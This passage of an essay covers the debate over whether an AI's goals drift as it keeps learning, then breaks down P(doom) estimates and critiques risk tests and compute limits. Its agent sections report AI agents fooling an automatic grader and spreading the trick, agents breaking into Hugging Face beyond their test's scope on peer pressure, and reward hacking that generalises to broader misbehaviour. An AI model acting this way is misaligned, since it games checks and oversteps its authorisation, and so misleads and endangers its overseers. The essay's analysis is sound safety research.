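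In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope had already objected to arguments that put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers make their choices for quite different reasons. This objection applies less to Ev, who plans, tests and debugs as an engineer would. But she is fictional, and Byrnes decides what surprises her. The story shows how a competent designer could go wrong by doing only sensible things, but not how often that would happen. Ev also leaves for 100,000 years, and no company would leave its product alone for that long.

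### Whether evolution failed

Some writers deny that humans are a failure by evolutionary standards. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, points out that humans have become over 10,000 times more successful, measured by gene copies, than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out, but he knows of none.

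A critic replied that natural selection rewards genes for becoming more common relative to their rivals, not for large numbers. A gene that spread to every member of a species while the population fell from a million to ten would be a complete success by that standard. The critic also pointed out that most people could have far more children than they do, and that few men are interested in donating sperm. In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell answered that individuals fail to reproduce in every species, and that success has to be measured across the population. The critic came to doubt that evolution has a goal in the relevant sense, but still thought that it had selected for one thing and produced minds that pursue another.

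Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, takes a broader view, in which selection favours whatever keeps existing. By that standard humans may do very well, perhaps by settling other galaxies. Commenters replied that survival helps with almost any goal, so it's no surprise that people pursue it. This objection seems decisive to me, since an AI with terrible goals would also want to survive and spread. It applies to Cannell's population figures too.

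Cannell's argument also depends on there being many AIs. He thinks a single AI is unlikely to take over the world, and compares such a takeover to one medieval person taking over by magic. In that case, he puts the chance that humans would still do reasonably well in evolutionary terms at only 50% to 90%.

### Judging goals and pursuing them

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite of Soares's claim. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which scores its outputs. The reward model is usually a small addition to a much larger system, yet it works well, which suggests to Millidge that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Young children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes offers himself as another example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but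 is firmly against making one. Millidge also argues that an AI can learn human values from ordinary text, because people write about them constantly, and that it can assume the worst when it isn't sure whether something is good.

Much of this is compatible with Soares's view. He expects advanced AIs to understand human values perfectly well, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to care. He wrote in 2022 that a language model's skill at answering moral questions is little evidence either way. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think a more intelligent chimp would give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes.

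Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly on learned habit, and he warns that a powerful system optimising directly against a reward model may find its flaws. DeepSeek's researchers saw a mild version of this when their proof-writing model improved and their verifier began to miss its errors, so they kept retraining the verifier. An open-ended learner whose sense of right and wrong stayed fixed would have the same problem, but nobody would be there to retrain it.

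The Goodfire essay adds that trainers may not recognise good values when they see them. For example, an AI with real empathy might spend time wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its efforts. Training would then favour an AI with stranger values that simply did the calculus.

### Keeping people in the loop

In his review, Byrnes is sceptical of three reasons for optimism. One is that people will take part in every step, as they do when they use a chatbot, and can say what they want whenever a discovery opens up new options. Byrnes thinks this extrapolates from systems that need people to select ideas and build on them. Another is some researchers' hope that AI will make alignment research ten times faster or do all of it. In his view, only an AI that could run the whole process alone could do that, and such an AI would already be dangerous.

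Given the sums above, the optimists' argument doesn't seem to require people to correct the system at every step. If someone undid a goal's accumulated error once every hundred lessons, the error would never grow much beyond 10σ. Developers could let a system learn for a week, test it, and restore the old weights if they disliked the result.

The harder problem is reading what the system has done. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 3,000 working years. People steered the agents successfully, but they did so by looking at summaries and results. They would increasingly have to rely on other AIs to tell them what to look at.

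### Whether good motives last

Another hope is that an AI could learn freely and still keep its good motives. An AI working on protein design would apply its growing abilities to proteins, without inventing new ways to satisfy the drives it acquired in training. Byrnes asks what would keep it focused on proteins. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he believes this, and thinks the situation is neither safe by default nor hopeless.

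There is some reason to hope that an AI's goals would hold as it learns. Byrnes himself says he doesn't want to take cocaine, although he knows his brain would find it rewarding. A system that can foresee a change in its goals has a reason to avoid it, since the change would make its present goals less likely to be achieved. This would preserve good and bad motives equally.

Byrnes also worries that even a perfectly obedient AI might not be enough to prevent disaster. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks is not nearly worth the risk, and an AI that only did what people asked would help them do it. An AI that argued them out of it would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get by copying their preferences. One reader suggested asking the AI what would happen under each plan and letting people decide. Byrnes replied that the AI would still choose what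 to mention and how to present it. This is a serious problem, but it is about what people would do with a reliable AI and gives no reason to think the AI's goals would change.

### Doing better than Ev

The third reason is that programmers have tools evolution lacked. They can examine a model's internal workings, and they could try to make it explicitly want the right thing, whereas evolution never got people to care about spreading their genes. Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to cause human extinction. He thinks the chosen goal would have to survive repeated rounds of new ideas without any correction, and there is no historical example of anyone locking a learned concept into a mind as a permanent goal.

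Readers of the review made two good points in reply. First, evolution could specify only crude drives, while a language model trains on court judgments, philosophy books and millions of stories in which people describe how events made them feel. Second, drives tied to sensations are easy to satisfy in unintended ways, while goals framed as concepts may hold up better. For example, ice cream satisfies a taste for sugar but not the goal of eating healthily. This is probably the best reason to expect AIs to do better than humans did.

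Byrnes's demand that the plan work without correction is also open to challenge. He makes it because he doesn't think an AI that accepts correction would be enough for a good future. Someone less worried about obedient AIs can keep correcting them, so the goal doesn't have to be right the first time.

He also mentions a way around the problem, in which developers would try to give AIs human-like social and moral drives and then accept wherever their thinking led. Most parents are similarly content to leave the future to their children's generation without knowing what it will decide to value. Byrnes doesn't think current training would produce AIs with such drives by default.

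### Agents that learn from each other

Nobody has an open-ended learner to test, but groups of agents already change the conditions in which they work. Google DeepMind saw cheating spread in a group of about 100 agents working on proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. It shared the trick in a common library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. So the same training produced both agents that cheated and agents that objected.

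The trick spread through text that the agents shared, so one agent's discovery changed the conditions for all the others. This is a small example of Byrnes's point that learners alter their own circumstances, but a weaker one, because the agents passed on a shortcut rather than a new goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Redwood Research quotes one agent that reasoned the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood suspects that training models to work as assistants to other agents has taught them to go along with their peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much the agents influenced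 each other, because most would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Lessons that reach the weights

An open-ended learner would change its weights, so experiments on training matter more than experiments on agents that only read each other's messages. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows up a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

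Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The company says that the model improved on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, even when the training covered a single subject. It also became harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or further training. The resistance to further training is directly relevant to the debate because an open-ended learner would keep training itself.

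Another, less encouraging OpenAI paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The models behaved differently on tests that resembled the documents, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar, and it was small in realistic chats and agent tasks. This may only mean that rewarding a model for what it does works better than giving it texts to read. Even so, Soares would predict that alignment fades as situations become less like training.

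Developers also use the output of one model to train the next. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that unwanted traits can survive in this data after developers remove the visibly bad examples. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that goals and habits might pass between generations of models through records of solved problems. Developers choose those records because they led to correct answers, so the next model could also learn values from them that no one has examined.

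### Whether today's models can settle it

Byrnes told a reader of his review that no observation of current language models can settle the argument, because the sharp left turn hasn't happened yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that the difficult case of supervising a system whose work people can't evaluate has barely come up, because people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly.

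Soares predicted that models would do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. If so, good results such as OpenAI's are only weak evidence against his view. The cheating by Google DeepMind's agents is also weak evidence for it, because the agents could cheat only through a flaw in their automatic grader, and someone who expects alignment to be a matter of patient engineering would expect such flaws too. It would be inconsistent to treat current models' failures as a warning but take no reassurance from their successes.

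Researchers can still use current models to test parts of the argument. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that further learning corrects beliefs but lets goals drift. To check this, researchers could let a model train on its own work for thousands of updates, as AlphaProof and TTT-Discover do, and regularly measure its honesty and its willingness to accept correction. If those measures declined in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, drift would be a real problem. If they stayed level in subjects far from the training, Soares's case would be weaker. Developers could repeat the experiment with each more capable generation to see whether the results improved or worsened.

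The experiment would be much weaker evidence about Ev's problem. Her humans passed every test she could run, and their drives didn't drift. The trouble began with inventions that didn't exist when she tested them, such as contraception, and a model that spends a thousand updates speeding up a chip calculation won't produce anything similar. Testers would need a system that can change its own circumstances, in surroundings where it can do no damage. Soares wrote that he might become less worried if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say in advance which ones. In 2026 AI systems passed several that would have seemed remarkable when he wrote, but mostly in mathematics, where proving new theorems gave them few new ways to act on the world.

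## What it does to estimates of catastrophic risk

Interviewers often ask AI researchers for their P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The answer is usually a single number. Splitting it into parts shows how much of it depends on open-ended learning and which new results should change it.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the chance that an open-ended learner arrives by some chosen date. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, for instance because people misuse language models or lose control of them. The total risk is

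$$R = qa + (1-q)b$$

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If *q* is 0.5, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, the open-ended learner contributes 30 percentage points and everything else contributes 5, so the total is 35%.

The same formula can be written as *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*). With these numbers, raising the chance of a learner by ten percentage points raises the risk by five. Someone who thinks an open-ended learner would be no more dangerous than an advanced language model sets *a* equal to *b*, so the chance of a learner doesn't affect their estimate. The argument over whether an AI's goals would hold as it learns is mostly about *a*, while experiments on what models gain from longer runs mostly help to estimate *q*.

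### Which results should change the estimate

Suppose that scores on tasks with a checker keep rising as models run longer. If an open-ended learner is on its way, you might expect this with a probability of 0.9. But you might also expect it with a probability of 0.7 if no learner is coming, because a system that makes many guesses and has a reliable checker improves with a bigger budget anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

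$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.7}\approx 0.56$$

The risk rises from 35% to 38%. Now suppose scores climb in the same way on tasks without a checker, and you would give this a probability of 0.6 if a learner is coming and 0.1 if not. Then *q* rises to 0.86 and the risk to 53%.

The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.3 for the checkable tasks and 6 for the others. About seven independent results on checkable tasks would change the estimate as much as one result on a task without a checker. The theorems of 2026 aren't independent results, because most of them can be explained the same way, by models doing well where checkers have trained and guided them.

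If a fair test on tasks without a checker found no gain from longer runs, the same assumptions would lower *q* to 0.31 and the risk to 25%. The poor scores in *TASTE* are some evidence that longer runs don't help, but that test didn't compare short runs with long ones, so the scores justify a smaller reduction.

Checkable results can also raise *b*. Models that run longer are much better at hacking, and a model that hacks well is dangerous whether or not it learns anything lasting. If such results raised *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 and *q* to 0.56, the total would be 42.5%, and more than half of the increase would come from *b*. So someone who agrees with Byrnes that the 2026 results reveal little about open-ended learning can still have good reason to be more worried than a year ago.

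METR researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and staff. In November 2026 they concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones.

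The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted much of it. Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who credit the company's fast-growing spending on computing. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, but computation used for experiments might still explain some of it.

Taken at face value, the finding should raise *q* only a little, since faster progress on gradable tasks is likely whether or not a learner is coming. The finding would matter much more if AI were equally good at helping people invent new learning algorithms, because a learner would then come sooner. Byrnes doubts that AI will be that good at this.

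### Where people's estimates fit

In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that if he had to pick a number for catastrophic risk it would be 90%, with "all sorts of caveats". He also said that language models would be unable to wipe out humans and run the world by themselves. When Shapira suggested that they might manage it without the ability they lack, Byrnes leaned towards no, then said he didn't know. It gives him some hope that companies concentrate their training on skills such as programming, and not on whatever it takes to seize power.

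Nearly all of Byrnes's 90% must therefore come from the open-ended learner. He hasn't given a value for *b*, but if it were 0.1, he could reach 90% only with a *q* of at least 0.89, even if the learner were certain to cause a catastrophe. He expects the new algorithm between 2030 and 2050, so he can't be that sure of seeing it within a decade, and his 90% makes sense only as a long-run estimate.

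In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of AI safety researchers expect language models themselves to develop into superintelligence, and he finds it baffling that so many reasonable people put the risk at 50% or less. These researchers could be as sure as he is that open-ended learning is coming and still reach a lower number, because they expect weaker versions first, which developers could study and correct. For example, invented values of 0.8 for *q*, 0.35 for *a* and 0.1 for *b* give a risk of 30%.

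Others think systems trained much like today's could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human preferences, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself in his November 2026 lectures.

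Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and will cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He also expects AI to automate AI research, as it has begun to automate mathematics. None of this requires Byrnes's missing algorithm, so Christiano's *b* is high, and the rising scores on checkable tasks matter much more to his estimate than to Byrnes's. Christiano's route could also lead to Byrnes's, since an AI that did research well enough might invent an open-ended learner.

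*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) reports a discussion about AIs that almost always behave well. Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that today's systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests, and about 80% confident that, if so, this will stay true up to early superintelligence. He still puts the risk from misalignment above 10%, because of what such systems might do in the remaining cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare lapses could make such AIs more likely.

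Rare lapses add up over a long run. If an AI makes a harmful choice once in a million decisions, a run of a million decisions has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In a model with fixed weights, the effects of a lapse usually end with the run, unless it has already done damage outside. An open-ended learner might learn to repeat the lapse, and Subramani's rare failure could then become the lasting bad goal that worries Cotton-Barratt.

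People also disagree about how much the good behaviour of current models should reduce an estimate. Shapira told Byrnes that using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made him slightly more hopeful, because it worked hard and then stopped for instructions. Byrnes replied that Claude's niceness isn't evidence either way about the different kind of AI he expects. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but still expresses great worry about later ones. Good behaviour now should lower *a* at least a little for someone who expects the learner to grow out of language models, but for Byrnes it can lower only *b*, which is already small.

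### What a single figure hides

Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Several in the table come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). It also quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Who | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom in general |
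| Steven Byrnes | 90% | Doom in general, with caveats |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom in general |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Doom in general |
| Liam Robins, blogger | 17.42% | Doom in general |
| Rohan Subramani | Over 10% | Misalignment alone, even if AIs nearly always behave as intended |

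The figures don't all refer to the same event. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an unnamed researcher on the alignment team of a major AI company gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. Either number could be called the researcher's P(doom).

The date an estimate runs to matters as much. If you think the learner is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2050, which is roughly Byrnes's range, and you keep the invented values of 0.6 and 0.1, your estimate of the risk is 22.5% by 2035, 35% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, with no change in your opinion about AI. The differences would be larger in reality because *b* would also grow with time.

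Two people can also give the same estimate for very different reasons. One might reach 35% with the values in the worked example. Another might put both *a* and *b* at 0.35, because they think today's kind of AI is dangerous enough without a breakthrough. A breakthrough on tasks without a checker would raise the first person's estimate to 53% and leave the second's at 35%.

Christiano stresses that the number depends on what people do. His 50% figure assumes they take the fastest and easiest route, so it is not his forecast. He hopes the real risk is much lower, although he thinks it would remain exceptionally high under realistic policies.

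The precision of some figures is misleading too. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. His odds of doom grew about sixfold, the same factor by which the invented result on tasks without a checker raised the odds of a learner. A change that large in one year matters far more than the digits after the decimal point. Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model or comparable past events to work from. Byrnes admits that his trouble imagining a good outcome is partly a fact about him.

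Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a broader objection. Its two authors, who have spent their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no expertise in AI, want people to look carefully at the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. Splitting an estimate helps with this, because it forces people to say which pathway they fear. But the inputs are still subjective, and the result of the worked example is no more reliable than the three guesses used to calculate it.

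### Why METR thinks current risk is low

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers of its own models. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post for security specialists.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing.

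Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concluded that current systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control.

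A model's limited abilities are a good reason for calm if its weights are fixed, because those abilities won't change much until there is a new version, which people can test. They are less reassuring in an open-ended learner, which could outgrow its limits while people were using it.

Suppose testers measure a time horizon of 14 hours, and assume for illustration that serious danger begins at a working year, which is about seven doublings away. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, closing that gap would take just over four years, and testers could examine many new models along the way. If an open-ended learner doubled its own horizon every week, it would close the gap in about seven weeks, possibly without its developers releasing a new model in that time.

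One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous skills that they hide from testers. A system that learns as it runs wouldn't need to hide a dangerous skill from testers if it acquired the skill after testing. Anthropic lists sudden changes in abilities and behaviour "with scale" among the limits of its analysis, but in a system that keeps learning, such changes could also come with longer running time.

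If the case for low risk could no longer rely on AI systems' limited ability, it would depend on alignment and safeguards, the parts of Anthropic's case that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing. That would be a reason to put *a* well above today's risk if an open-ended learner arrived soon.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Safety testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use. AISI points out that a score still rising when the model reaches the limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even AISI's 50-million-token budget, which made the horizon on hacking tasks seven times longer, is small compared with what a company can use. OpenAI's agents wrote 2,600 times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem.

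AISI's answer is to test models at several budgets and work out a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. It is also trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. This should work reasonably well for language models whose scores level off, but an open-ended learner would have no minimum informative budget because it would keep reaching harder tasks.

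Testers could instead measure how fast the system improves and give each result an expiry date. In the example above, a passing score would be valid for less than seven weeks, and a cautious developer would test again every week or two. The expiry date would be too late if one discovery suddenly let the system solve problems across a whole field.

The developer could also freeze the weights between tests, so that customers always use a version that testers have examined. Customers would lose some of the benefit of a system that learns from its work, and a competitor that did not freeze its weights would have the better product. This problem is more commercial than technical, and regulators could do something about it.

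### Limits on large training runs

Governments could try to reduce the risk by limiting very large training runs. This makes sense if the danger lies in successors of today's language models, because few companies can afford such runs. If Byrnes is right that his algorithm needs little computation, limits would do much less. Suppose a law required permission for any run above 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. By his guess, a developer could train the new system from scratch 500 times with that much computation. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it is known.

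In the worked example, the benefit of limiting large runs depends heavily on this guess. The open-ended learner accounts for 30 of the 35 points of risk. If it takes little compute to train, even a perfect limit could remove at most the other 5 points. If it needs a large cluster, the limit could in principle remove all 35. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely could expect the limit to remove at most 20 points, which would still be a lot for one policy.

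A limit that counts only the original training would also miss the computing an open-ended learner uses to learn after release. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a system would use 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 days, so a learner could be well under the limit at release and far over it a month later. The law would have to count that later computing too.

Byrnes also sees a political difficulty, because researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can tell campaigners against AI that they dislike language models too, and describe their own work as more controllable. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere. He has almost no hope that governments could regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results, but he still wants the more powerful technology to arrive later and thinks some regulation is slightly helpful.

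### How much warning there would be

There are already many warning signs from language models, and people mostly disagree about how to interpret them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, and Christiano, who sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government within six months. The magazine calls the prediction of an overthrown government so soon an outlier, and reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

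Companies also set thresholds meant to work as alarms. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. That delay is tolerable for models with fixed weights, but the hypothetical learner that doubled its horizon weekly would have become dangerous in less than half that time.

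If the new algorithm took two years to reach superintelligence, the longest Byrnes expects, there would be time for about six 16-week reviews, and for none if it took a single training run. He doubts that anyone outside the laboratory would see the early versions, because developers would gain more by improving them than by selling them. He also told Shapira that he expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment, so in his view mass job losses would come too late to serve as a warning.

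A group with a big lead could choose to go slowly and test at every step. Byrnes thinks this would require keeping the algorithm very secret and would realistically give the group months, not years, of extra time.

More time would help only if people could use it to make the world harder to take over. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could do this by using up the opportunities a hostile AI would need, such as unprotected computers and cheap chips. Byrnes calls these opportunities free energy and argues that a much more capable system would find new ones its predecessors couldn't see, even if AIs of roughly human ability had been working everywhere for five years. His argument is strongest if the jump in capability between generations is very large. If each generation were only slightly better than the last, the defenders would have most of the same ideas as the attacker, and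 far more machines.

In the worked example, if a slower arrival let people halve *a* to 0.3, the total risk would fall from 35% to 20%. Byrnes doesn't expect that much time, so he wants researchers to work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the new algorithm still looks like a toy.
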